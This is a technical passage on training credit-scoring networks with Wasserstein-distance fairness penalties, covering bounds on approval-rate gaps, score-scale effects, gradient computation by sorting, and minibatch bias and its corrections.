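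| German credit | 2 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Communities and crime | 8 | 7.649 | 0.273 |

By the sum, bank marketing looks six times as unequal as German credit. Per pair, it is the more equal of the two.

Hu and colleagues use the largest W1 between any one group and everyone's pooled scores, instead of a sum. For the three groups above, this maximum is 0.083, which is the distance for both B and C. It does not grow just because there are more groups, and a group far from the pooled scores still shows up when many other groups are close to them.

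### Small W1, large gap

Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.49 and everyone in group B scores 0.51. W1 is only 0.02, but at a threshold of 0.5, everyone in B is approved and nobody in A is. The averaging theorem still holds, since the gap in approval rates is 100 percentage points at 2% of thresholds and zero at the rest, but a bank that uses 0.5 has the full gap.

Reducing W1 between two groups' scores doesn't necessarily reduce the largest gap between their CDFs. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (Pagès and Panloup, 2026) gives an example in which one distribution has everyone at 0.5, while the other has half its members at 0.5 and half slightly above. As the upper half moves down towards 0.5, W1 shrinks to zero, but this gap stays at one half until the two distributions coincide.

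W1 can be tiny even when the Kolmogorov distance between two groups' scores is 1. Whether this is a defect depends on how the scores are used. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* requires a measure to be small when the groups' scores differ only slightly, just as a measure of income inequality should be tiny if two groups' incomes differ by a tiny amount. When the scores are used for yes-or-no decisions, a small W1 doesn't always rule out a large gap between the groups' rates of yes decisions, so a developer who trains with W1 needs to know when it does.

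It does so when the scores are spread out. Suppose that group B's scores have a density of at most C, so that a stretch of scores of length h contains at most a share C·h of the group. Let D be the largest gap between the CDFs, and suppose that A's CDF is the higher one at the threshold t where this gap occurs. To the right of t, A's CDF cannot fall, and B's can rise at a rate of at most C. The gap therefore takes a distance of at least D/C to close, and the area between the curves over that distance is at least that of a triangle with height D and base D/C. If B's CDF is the higher one, the same argument works to the left of t. W1 is the whole area between the curves, so

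$$W_1 \;\ge\; \frac{D^2}{2C} \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad D \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,C\,W_1}$$

Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves the same inequality from the dual side. Ross replaces the step function at a threshold with a ramp of width ε and slope 1/ε, so the groups' averages of the ramp differ by at most W1/ε. This replacement adds an error of at most Cε/2, and choosing the ε that minimises the sum of the two terms gives the bound.

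The bound needs a density limit for only one of the groups, so it holds if the larger group's scores are spread smoothly, even if the smaller group's scores are clustered at a few values. The table shows the largest yes-rate gap that the bound allows.

| W1 | C = 2 | C = 5 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.005 | 14% | 22% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 6% | 10% | 20% |

Because the bound grows with the square root of W1, halving it requires cutting W1 to a quarter. The constant in the bound cannot be improved in general. If B's scores are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 and everyone in A scores 0.4, then C = 5, W1 = 0.1, and the bound is 100%, which equals the actual gap at a threshold just above 0.4. The bound is loose in milder cases. For two groups with scores uniform on 0 to 0.9 and on 0.1 to 1, W1 is 0.1 and the largest gap is 11%, but the bound is 47%.

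The assumption of a bounded density can fail in ordinary models. A network whose inputs are a few categories gives many people identical scores, so the scores have no density. Confident classifiers push scores towards 0 and 1, where the density may grow without limit. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (Gaunt and Li, 2022) gives weaker guarantees for such cases. For instance, if the density grows like one over the square root of the distance to 0, the bound on the largest gap shrinks only with the cube root of W1.

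### Probabilities, log-odds and the scale of the score

Most networks that output a probability first compute its log-odds and then convert it. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so a developer could apply the penalty to either. The two choices can disagree about which model is fairer. Take two models that each score four people per group:

- Model J gives group A the scores 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and group B 0.20, 0.56, 0.70 and 0.90.
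- Model K gives group A the scores 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.96, and group B 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.99.

| Distance | Model J | Model K | Closer to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 on probabilities | 0.015 | 0.0075 | K |
| W1 on log-odds | 0.060 | 0.354 | J |
| Kolmogorov, either scale | 0.25 | 0.25 | tie |

The log-odds scale stretches the ends of the probability range. The step from 0.96 to 0.99 covers 1.42 units of log-odds, compared with 0.24 for the step from 0.50 to 0.56. In terms of the averaging theorem, a threshold drawn uniformly on the log-odds scale falls near a probability of 0 or 1 much more often than one drawn uniformly on the probability scale.

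*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, by researchers at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, warns that a company could exploit this by shrinking the stretches of the scale where the groups differ and widening the others. In the running example, squeezing each of the four stretches where the CDFs differ to a hundredth of its width cuts W1 from 0.1 to 0.001. If the company moves its thresholds to match, every decision stays the same.

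Researchers at the American card lender Discover reached the opposite conclusion in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*. They require a bias measure to change under such transformations, since doubling every income also doubles the income gap. The argument is convincing for quantities with a fixed unit, such as income or a price, but not for a score that a lender only compares with a cut-off.

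The prediction loss partly protects against this kind of rescaling during training, because it rewards scores that match the true probabilities, but the protection weakens as λ grows. A network can lower W1 by pulling every score halfway towards 0.5. This changes group A's scores to 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 and group B's to 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. W1 falls from 0.1 to 0.05, although everyone's rank and every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. The Kolmogorov distance is still 0.25 and the rank-based W1 is still 0.125, so computing either one alongside W1 shows whether a penalty has moved the groups closer together or only shrunk the scale.

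## How gradient descent lowers the 1-Wasserstein distance

For two lists of scores, W1 is the average gap between the scores of people with the same rank. Gradient descent lowers it by moving the two scores at each rank towards each other.

### One training step

Suppose a minibatch contains m people from each group. One training step has five parts:

1. The network scores everyone in the minibatch.
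2. The program splits the scores by group and sorts each list from lowest to highest.
3. It pairs the lowest score in group A with the lowest in group B, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.
4. It averages the absolute gaps within the pairs, multiplies the average by λ and adds the result to the prediction loss.
5. It differentiates the total loss with respect to each score. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, turns these derivatives into a gradient for every parameter.

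With a₍ₖ₎ and b₍ₖ₎ for the k-th lowest scores in each group, part 4 computes

$$W_1 \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big|a_{(k)}-b_{(k)}\big|$$

Automatic differentiation can handle a Wasserstein penalty on a minibatch, because the formula above is an ordinary function of 2m numbers. Risser, Gonzalez Sanz and colleagues (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, had argued that it could not, because the penalty compares whole distributions. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, use automatic differentiation to train a credit-risk network with this penalty. They sort the scores, compute W1 exactly and backpropagate through the result.

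### Why the pairing can stay fixed

The best pairing depends on the scores, so it may change when they move. The program can still ignore this when it differentiates, because W1 is the smallest average gap that any pairing achieves. Suppose we keep the current best pairing while the scores move a little. Its average gap equals W1 at the start and can't fall below W1 afterwards, so if we plot both against the size of the movement, the two curves touch at the current scores without crossing. Smooth curves that touch this way have the same slope at that point, so differentiating the fixed pairing's average gap gives the gradient of W1. Mathematicians call this an envelope argument.

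Jiang and colleagues state the result in terms of the transport plan. If the cost of moving one person's score to another's rises slightly, W1 rises by that amount times the share of the group that the plan moves between those two people. If the plan does not match them, W1 does not change.

With the pairing fixed, raising one score by a small amount ε changes one gap by ε and the average by ε/m. The derivative is therefore +1/m for a score above its partner's and −1/m for a score below it, regardless of the size of the gap. In the running example, m is 4. Group A's 0.2 and 0.4 are above their partners in B, so their derivatives are +1/4, while 0.6 and 0.8 are below theirs and have derivatives of −1/4. The signs are reversed in group B. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, so A's low scores fall and its high scores rise.

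The test function min(s, 1 − s), which attains the maximum in the IPM expression for W1, gives the same derivatives. Its slope is +1 below 0.5 and −1 above, and each derivative in group A is that slope divided by 4. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, prove a general version of this for networks that generate images. They have to approximate the test function with a second network, whereas for scores on a line, sorting gives the exact answer.

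This argument assumes that W1 is smooth, but W1 has two kinds of corners. The first occurs when partners have equal scores, because |a − b| has no single slope at zero. A subgradient replaces the gradient there, and any value between −1/m and 1/m is valid, though software usually takes 0. The second occurs when two people in the same group have equal scores. If two people in A both score 0.4 and their partners in B score 0.3 and 0.7, the program has to choose which of the two goes down and which goes up, but W1 falls either way.

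Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, proves that when the penalty averages squared gaps, the sorted formula gives a valid subgradient however the program breaks ties. The theorem excludes W1 because of the corner at equal scores. In Le's counterexample, points are spread evenly around a circle. Rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, so the true slope is 0, but the envelope formula allows any slope from −1 to 1. The argument above is enough for a minibatch in which all the scores differ. The corner becomes a problem when the groups' score distributions are nearly equal.

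### From scores to parameters

With θ for the network's parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta W_1 \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \operatorname{sign}\!\big(a_{(k)}-b_{(k)}\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\, a_{(k)}-\nabla_\theta\, b_{(k)}\big)$$

The penalty's gradient has the same magnitude for every score, but its effect on the network depends on the score. If the network computes log-odds and then converts them to a probability s, a small change in the log-odds changes s by s(1 − s) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so a person at 0.99 contributes about 1/25 as much to the gradient on the log-odds as a person at 0.5, even if both are equally far from their partners. A penalty on the log-odds themselves would not have this factor.

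Risser and colleagues derive a different gradient. For W1 it also keeps only the sign of the gap, but it divides by the share of the group's scores that lie nearby, so people with unusual scores are pushed harder. This division, which is absent from the sorted formula, appears to be a mistake, because the integral in their derivation contains the density once as a divisor and once as a weight, and these cancel.

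### Groups of different sizes

Real minibatches rarely contain equal numbers from each group, so one person may need several partners. Let A have n people and B have m. Le gives a compact formula. List the fractions 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 and 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 together in increasing order, call them h₁ to hₙ₊ₘ, and set h₀ = 0. Then

$$W_1 \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{n+m} \big|\,a_{(\lceil n h_k\rceil)}-b_{(\lceil m h_k\rceil)}\big|\,(h_k-h_{k-1})$$

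where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Between two neighbouring fractions the partners stay the same, so each gap counts in proportion to the length of its stretch. Suppose A has two people, at 0.4 and 0.8, and B has three, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Stretch of ranks | Length | Score in A | Score in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
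| 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The weighted sum is about 0.133. Medina-Olivares and colleagues print a similar formula but take each quantile at the lower end of its interval. That gives 0.167 here, so Le's version is the one to copy.

A derivative is no longer always plus or minus one over the group size. The person at 0.4 is above one partner, with weight 1/3, and below another, with weight 1/6, so the derivative is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 instead of 1/2. The person at 0.5 in group B has partners at 0.4 and 0.8 with equal weights, so the two terms cancel and the penalty does not move that score at this step. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance*, a 2017 paper, covers the simpler case in which one group is a whole number of times larger than the other. Each person in the smaller group then has that many consecutive partners.

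The penalty has a larger effect on each member of the smaller group. In a minibatch with 85 women and 171 men, the derivative with respect to a woman's score can be as large as 1/85 in absolute value, but for a man's score it is at most 1/171. The derivatives over the whole minibatch add up to zero because each pair of scores contributes two derivatives of equal size and opposite sign.

The whole step in pseudocode, with lists numbered from 1, is:

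```
for each minibatch (x, y, group):
    s = network(x)
    a = sort(s where group is A);   n = length(a)
    b = sort(s where group is B);   m = length(b)
    h = sort(1/n, 2/n, ..., 1, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1)
    width = differences between neighbours in (0, h)
    mid = h - width/2
    penalty = sum(width * |a[ceil(n*mid)] - b[ceil(m*mid)]|)
    loss = mean(prediction_loss(s, y)) + lambda * penalty
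    backpropagate the loss and update the network
```

The code looks up partners at the middle of each stretch because computers round fractions. In ordinary double precision, 100 × 0.28 comes out slightly above 28, so rounding up would select the 29th person. *Flow-based Alignment Approaches for Probability Measures in Different Spaces* (2019) gives an equivalent method that avoids these fractions. The method goes up both sorted lists together and, at each step, matches as much weight as the two current people have left. It also allows unequal weights, which many surveys use.

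Sorting is the only slow step, and its running time grows like n log n. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the running time for a general transport problem as order n³ log n. With 10,000 people per group, the second expression is about 100 million times the first. A general solver also stores the distance between every person in A and every person in B, which is 100 million numbers. The sorted method needs memory only in proportion to n (*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, 2025).

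### How far each step goes

If we ignore the prediction loss and let gradient descent move each of the eight scores in the running example individually, a step of size η (often called the learning rate) moves each score by η/4 towards its partner.

| Step size | Group A after one step | Group B after one step | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.175, 0.375, 0.625, 0.825 | 0.125, 0.325, 0.675, 0.875 | 0.05 |
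| 0.2 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.65, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.65, 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.125, 0.325, 0.675, 0.875 | 0.175, 0.375, 0.625, 0.825 | 0.05 |

A step of 0.2 makes the groups equal. A step of 0.3 overshoots and reverses the order of every pair. All the derivatives then change sign, so a second step of 0.3 returns each score to where it started, and W1 alternates between 0.1 and 0.05 until training ends. The derivatives do not shrink as the gap closes, so the developer has to reduce the step size during training.

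The squared 2-Wasserstein distance behaves differently because its gradient shrinks as the groups approach each other. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) describes W2 as the root-mean-square gap across ranks, so its square is the average squared gap, and the derivative for a score is 2/m times the gap to its partner. In the running example, a step size of 0.2 shrinks each gap by 20%, from 0.1 to 0.08, and a step size of 0.3 shrinks it to 0.07. Any step size below 1 in this example brings the groups together without overshooting.

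*Towards Understanding Gradient Dynamics of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance via Critical Point Analysis* (2025) gives a formula in which the derivative of the distance of order p has the sign of the gap and a size proportional to the gap raised to the power p − 1. The size is therefore constant at p = 1 and proportional to the gap at p = 2. Risser and colleagues, who use W2, point out that the W1 gradient does not depend on the size of the gap.

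This matters when the gaps are uneven. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 0.02 and 0.30. A gradient step on W1 with step size 0.02 reduces both by 0.02, which closes the small gap and leaves the other at 0.28. A gradient step on the squared W2 with step size 0.1 reduces both by 20%, to 0.016 and 0.24. The W1 penalty therefore closes small gaps while large ones remain, and the squared W2 penalty mostly reduces the large ones.

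The prediction loss makes this contrast sharper. Suppose it is squared error and the eight scores are the true probabilities, so they would not move without a penalty. With a W1 penalty, each score moves towards its partner until the prediction loss pulls it back equally hard, which happens after a distance of exactly λ. Each gap therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.06 at λ = 0.02, and the groups become equal at λ = 0.05. With the squared W2 penalty, each gap settles at 0.1/(1 + 4λ), which is 0.083 at λ = 0.05 and still 0.02 at λ = 1. In this setting, W1 therefore makes the groups exactly equal at a finite λ, while squared W2 only shrinks the gaps. Lasso and ridge regression differ in the same way, since lasso can set regression coefficients exactly to zero and ridge only shrinks them.

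A network's scores can't move as freely as these eight numbers because each parameter affects many people's scores at once. So a step that brings one pair together may pull another apart.

### Several groups and a fixed target

With more than two groups, Jiang and colleagues move every group's scores towards the W1 barycentre, the distribution that requires the fewest changed decisions. Their algorithm starts from a logistic regression trained without a penalty. It computes the barycentre of the groups' scores and draws a list of target scores from it. At each step it sorts each group's scores, pairs them with the target scores by the unequal-size rule, and updates the parameters. The gradient treats the target scores as constants.

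A setting in the algorithm controls how often the barycentre is recomputed. In the experiments it was computed only once, at the start, followed by up to 80,000 gradient steps of about 0.02 seconds each. Computing the barycentre is the slow part, and the experiments used an approximate solver on 50 or 90 bins of scores. Once the scores are paired, each gradient takes time proportional to the number of scores, because the transport plan has few non-zero entries.

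For the three equal groups used earlier, the barycentre has scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Gradient descent moves only the scores that differ from their targets. These are 0.4 in group A; 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 in group B; and 0.5 and 0.6 in group C. A step size of 0.4 moves each of them by 0.1. Groups A and B then match the barycentre exactly, but the 0.6 in group C rises only to 0.7, which is 0.1 below its target of 0.8.

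Computing the target only once does not harm parity, because groups that all match the same target also match one another. As the parameters change, however, the target may no longer be the one closest to the groups' current scores. It is still the one closest to the original classifier's scores, which may suit a developer who wants to change few of that classifier's decisions.

When two groups differ in size, using a fixed W1 barycentre as the target moves only the smaller group's scores, as in the motor insurance example. If the penalty compares the two groups directly, both groups' scores move, and each person's score in the smaller group moves further. The average over everyone stays the same as long as the scores are free to move. If every man in that example had the men's average chance of a claim and every woman the women's, descent on W1 between the two groups would bring both to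 the overall average of 8.67%.

Jiang and colleagues weight the prediction loss by α and the penalty by 1 − α, and they tried α = 0 and α = 0.5. With α = 0, training uses no prediction loss, so accuracy depends on the starting point and on stopping early. They recommend early stopping as a way to control the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### A slope where other distances are flat

Gradient descent needs a penalty that changes when the scores move slightly. Suppose that everyone in group A scores 0.5 and everyone in group B scores 0.5 + θ. W1 is |θ|, so its slope is 1 whenever B is above A. Several other distances are the same for every θ except 0:

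| Distance | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.01 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite | infinite | none |

The Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities, and it is infinite when the first group has scores where the second has none. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each group with an equal mixture of both, but it equals its maximum, log 2, whenever the groups don't overlap. Neither divergence therefore changes when the gap between non-overlapping groups shrinks from 0.4 to 0.01.

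Arjovsky and colleagues made this argument about networks that generate images, using two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) repeats it with single points. Images occupy a thin region of a high-dimensional space, so the real and generated distributions may not overlap at all. But two groups' scores all lie between 0 and 1, and the score distributions of the full populations usually overlap a great deal.

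Finite samples cause the problem for fairness penalties. Two people in a minibatch rarely have exactly the same score unless the inputs are a few categories, so the total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence between two groups' raw scores are usually at their maximum, even when both sets of scores come from the same distribution. Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for using a Wasserstein distance. The Kolmogorov distance is less extreme and best describes yes-or-no decisions, but it depends only on the order of the pooled scores. A movement too small to change that order leaves the distance unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient.

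Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that W1 to a fixed distribution changes continuously with the parameters of an ordinary feedforward network and has a gradient at almost every parameter setting. They show that this fails for the Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler divergences. In fairness training, both distributions change, since both groups' scores depend on the same parameters. W1 between the groups is still continuous because, by the triangle inequality, it can change by at most the sum of the distances the two distributions move.

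W1 gives a useful slope, but it does not make training convex. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes this for generative networks trained with W1 instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and it is also true here. Suppose group B scores 0.3 and 0.7. The two people in group A match this exactly if they score 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.7 and 0.3. W1 is zero at both solutions but 0.2 halfway between them, where both people score 0.5. Which solution gradient descent reaches depends on who starts with the higher score.

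The flat distances also become usable if the developer smooths the scores first. Arjovsky and colleagues object to adding noise to images, the equivalent remedy, because it blurs them, but smoothing a list of scores for the penalty doesn't have this drawback. If a normal distribution with standard deviation σ replaces each score, the Kullback-Leibler divergence in the example above becomes θ²/(2σ²), which has a nonzero slope at every θ except 0. The developer then has to choose σ. At θ = 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 with σ = 0.1 and 50 with σ = 0.01, so the same λ gives a penalty 100 times as strong with the smaller σ.

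## Gradient errors with small batches and nearly equal groups

Each training step computes the fairness penalty from the few people in one minibatch. Two random samples almost always differ a little, even when their groups have identical score distributions. The sampled W1 is therefore too large on average, and part of its gradient acts to reduce differences that exist only in the sample.

### Identical groups at a positive distance

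Suppose both groups' scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so the true W1 is zero, and a minibatch contains n people from group A and m from group B. The share of A's sample scoring t or less varies between batches with variance t(1 − t)/n, and B's share with variance t(1 − t)/m. The gap between the two shares is then roughly normal, with mean zero and variance t(1 − t)(1/n + 1/m). The absolute value of such a variable averages √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation. W1 is the area between the CDFs, so integrating over t gives

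$$\mathbb E\,[W_1] \;\approx\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\tfrac1n+\tfrac1m}\int_0^1\!\sqrt{t(1-t)}\,dt \;=\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{8}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac1n+\tfrac1m}\;\approx\; 0.31\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n+\tfrac1m}$$

With a minority that makes up 10% of the population, this comes to:

| Batch size | Minority and majority members | Expected W1 between identical groups | Chance that a random batch has no minority member |
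|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 and 7 | 0.33 | 43% |
| 32 | 3 and 29 | 0.19 | 3% |
| 256 | 26 and 230 | 0.065 | practically zero |

W1 is 0.1 in the running example. In batches of 32, the estimated W1 between two identical groups averages almost twice that. Reducing this average to 0.01 would take a batch of about 11,000 people.

Rychener and colleagues prove that a minibatch overstates every IPM in this way. For any fixed test function, the gap between the two groups' sample averages equals the true gap on average. But the IPM is the largest gap over all test functions, and the function that gives the largest gap is chosen after the sample is drawn, so it partly fits the sampling noise. The minibatch IPM is therefore, on average, at least as large as the true IPM. The same holds for any convex increasing function of the IPM, such as its square. If the groups have the same distribution, the overstatement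 is strictly positive unless everyone has the same score.

The overstatement is small at scores where the groups' CDFs are far apart. When the true gap is much larger than the sampling noise, the estimated gap has the correct sign in nearly every minibatch, so overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. The overstatement comes from scores where the true gap is small or zero. A successful penalty shrinks the gap at more and more scores, so the overstatement matters most late in training.

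Test sets have the same problem. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) examines it for the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of image generators based on W2. The distance between two parts of the same image collection should have been close to zero, but with 10,000 images it was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew. The paper also constructs a case in which estimates from 50,000 samples reliably rank two distributions in the wrong order. The census income test set that Rychener and colleagues use has 12,661 people, about a third of them women. Even if men's and women's scores followed the same uniform distribution, W1 on a test set of that size would average about 0.006, so a difference of a few thousandths between two models is weak evidence that one is fairer.

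### How the bias changes the gradient

The overstatement affects training because it depends on the scores, whereas a constant would have zero gradient. If the two identical groups have scores spread uniformly over a range of width r instead of 1, the expected W1 is r times as large, so the network can reduce the penalty by narrowing the range. The penalty therefore keeps pulling everyone's scores together after the groups have become equal, which makes the scores less informative.

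This is easy to see when a minibatch contains one person from each group. W1 is then just the distance between two scores. *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein* (2019) notes that minibatches interpolate between the average distance over all pairs, when the batch has one person per group, and the full transport distance, when it contains everybody. Averaging over every possible batch from the running example gives:

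| People drawn from each group of four | Average W1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.100 |

The gradients differ too. In the table below, a positive derivative means that gradient descent lowers the score.

| Score | Derivative of the full W1 | Average derivative with one person per group |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.2 | +1/4 | −1/8 |
| A: 0.4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| A: 0.6 | −1/4 | 0 |
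| A: 0.8 | −1/4 | +1/8 |
| B: 0.1 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| B: 0.3 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| B: 0.7 | +1/4 | +1/8 |
| B: 0.9 | +1/4 | +1/4 |

The full gradient lowers the score of 0.2 in group A towards its partner at 0.1. With one person per group in each batch, three of the four possible partners are above 0.2, so the score rises on average. Every score, on average, either moves towards 0.5 or stays where it is. *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (2021) proves that minibatch gradients are unbiased for the average minibatch loss. Gradient descent therefore minimizes that loss, which is 0.325 here (the first row of the earlier table), rather than W1, which is 0.1.

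Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, analysed the bias in the simplest possible case. A share θ* of the population scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. A model tries to match this with its own share θ. W1 is |θ − θ*|, so its derivative is +1 when θ is too high and −1 when it is too low. If the developer estimates θ* from m sampled people, the derivative depends on whether θ is above the share in the sample. Over many samples these derivatives cancel when θ is at the *median* of the sampled shares, which is generally not θ*:

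- With θ* = 0.6 and one person per sample, θ goes to 1.
- With θ* = 0.6 and six people per sample, θ settles at 2/3.
- With θ* = 0.9 and five people per sample, θ goes to 1, so the model gives everyone the same score.

Bellemare and colleagues prove that for every sample size there is some pair of shares for which the average derivative is wrong by at least 0.27. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that this pair changes as the sample grows. For a fixed pair of different shares, the bias disappears with more data. Bellemare and colleagues show that this also holds in general, provided that the two CDFs differ at almost every score. The bias disappears slowly when the shares are nearly equal. With θ* = 0.5, it is at least 1/6 for any θ that exceeds θ* by less than 1/√(8m), which is 2.2 percentage points when m = 256.

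In fairness training, both groups are samples, so the noise is larger. For the earlier minibatch of 85 women and 171 men, the gap between the sampled CDFs near the median score has a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. The sampled gap has the wrong sign in about 7% of minibatches if the true gap is 10 points, and in 38% if it is 2 points. In those minibatches, the penalty pushes scores in that region in the wrong direction. Averaged over minibatches, the push for the 2-point gap is only about 24% of its full size.

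Bellemare and colleagues tested the consequences by training a network to predict a probability distribution over the year a song was written. Training on the sampled Wasserstein loss gave much worse results than training on the squared L2 distance between CDFs, which they call the Cramér distance. Training on the Cramér distance even gave a lower Wasserstein loss on the test set. Each song has only one true year, so this is the extreme case of one sample per distribution. A fairness penalty with 85 people in its smaller group is much less affected.

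### Leaving out self-pairs

W1 integrates |gap|, where the gap is the difference between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions. Its minibatch gradients are biased because the derivative of |gap| is the sign of the gap, and the average sign over many batches can differ from the sign of the average gap. The derivative of a squared gap is proportional to the gap itself, so sampling errors average out. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, among the integrals of |gap|^p, only p = 2 gives unbiased gradients in their setting.

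In their setting, however, only the fixed target is a sample. In fairness training both groups are samples, and both depend on the network's parameters, so the squared gap also contains sampling variance that the network can reduce by narrowing the scores. A small correction removes it. The energy distance, which is twice the squared L2 distance between CDFs, can be written in terms of pairs of people:

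$$\text{energy distance} \;=\; 2\,\mathbb E|a-b| \;-\; \mathbb E|a-a'| \;-\; \mathbb E|b-b'|$$

In the running example, the average distance is 0.325 between the groups, 0.25 within group A and 0.35 within group B. These averages give the plug-in estimate of 0.05 found earlier. But four of the 16 pairs within each group are self-pairs, which match a person with themselves and have distance zero. Two people drawn independently from a large population are almost never the same person, so self-pairs make the within-group averages too low. Without them, the averages are 4.0/12 = 0.333 and 5.6/12 = 0.467, and the estimate becomes 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15.

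A distance can't be negative, but an estimate of one must sometimes be negative to average zero for identical groups. If the eight people are a sample, the value of −0.15 means the samples differ by less than samples from identical groups with this much spread usually would by chance. If the eight people are the whole population, the correct value is 0.05.

For a kernel k, the same correction to the squared MMD is

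$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(a_i,a_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(b_i,b_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j)$$

Each term is an average over pairs, with no maximum or sign taken after sampling, so the estimate is unbiased for any batch with at least two people per group. Its gradient is also unbiased only if the derivative of the average equals the average of the derivatives. Bellemare and colleagues assumed this, and Bińkowski and colleagues proved it for almost every parameter setting of ordinary feedforward networks, including those that use ReLU, the activation function max(z, 0). Their result does not extend to a kernel trained to tell the two samples apart, but a fairness penalty on scores can use a fixed kernel.

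W1 has no self-pairs to leave out, so one can subtract the expected W1 between two minibatches from the same group, averaged over both groups. With one person per group, this turns 0.325 into 0.325 − (0.25 + 0.35)/2 = 0.025, which is half the energy distance. *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* also proposes a corrected loss that is zero when the distributions are equal.

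### Batches with at least two people from each group

The corrected formula divides by n − 1, so it fails if a group has only one member in the batch. This can happen with any fixed batch size when data arrive as a stream. Rychener and colleagues therefore let the batch size vary, drawing people until the batch has reached its target size and contains at least two members of each group.

With a 10% minority and a target batch size of 8, about 81% of batches need extra people. It takes 20 draws on average to get a second minority member, so the average batch has about 20 people.

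The extra draws distort the prediction loss because an extended batch always ends with a member of the scarce group and so over-represents that group. Suppose the batch ends after 12 people, two of whom are in the scarce group. In a plain average, those two would have 2/12, or 17%, of the weight. Rychener and colleagues give each of them a weight of 1/22 and each of the other ten people a weight of 1/11, which lowers the scarce group's share to 9%. In an extended batch of N people, each of the two scarce-group members gets a weight of 1/(2(N − 1)) and everyone else gets 1/(N − 1). This gives the same loss as dropping each of the two scarce-group members in turn and averaging the results. Batches that reach the target size without extension need no correction.

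With both corrections, the gradient of the whole objective is unbiased under mild conditions on the loss and the kernel. Gradient descent with a suitable step-size schedule then converges in expectation to a point where the true gradient is zero.

A simpler method works if the developer has a fixed dataset instead of a stream. Everyone's group is known in advance, so each batch can include a fixed number of people from each group, with at least two from the smaller one. The batch size no longer varies, so the loss needs no correction. For equal opportunity, each group needs at least two people with label 1, and Rychener and colleagues raised their batch size to 512 on two smaller datasets for this reason.

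### Experiments with small batches

Rychener and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected gradients in two experiments, both with the energy distance as the penalty. The first was a regression on artificial data. Each person had ten features, the last of which was the group, and the target was the largest of five linear functions of the features, whose coefficients changed after every 2,000 people to imitate a changing environment. The network had one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units, and λ was 2.

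With uncorrected gradients and a batch size of 4, the test loss stopped improving after about 500 people, at a relatively high level. With a batch size of 50, it fell more slowly but was still falling after 4,000 people. A developer using uncorrected gradients therefore had to choose between fast training and a good final model, while corrected gradients with a target of 4 gave both. The poor result for uncorrected gradients at a batch size of 4 is expected, because with two people per group, half of the within-group pairs are self-pairs. The penalty then counts only half of the true spread within each group and rewards predictions that hardly vary. These results are averages over only five runs.

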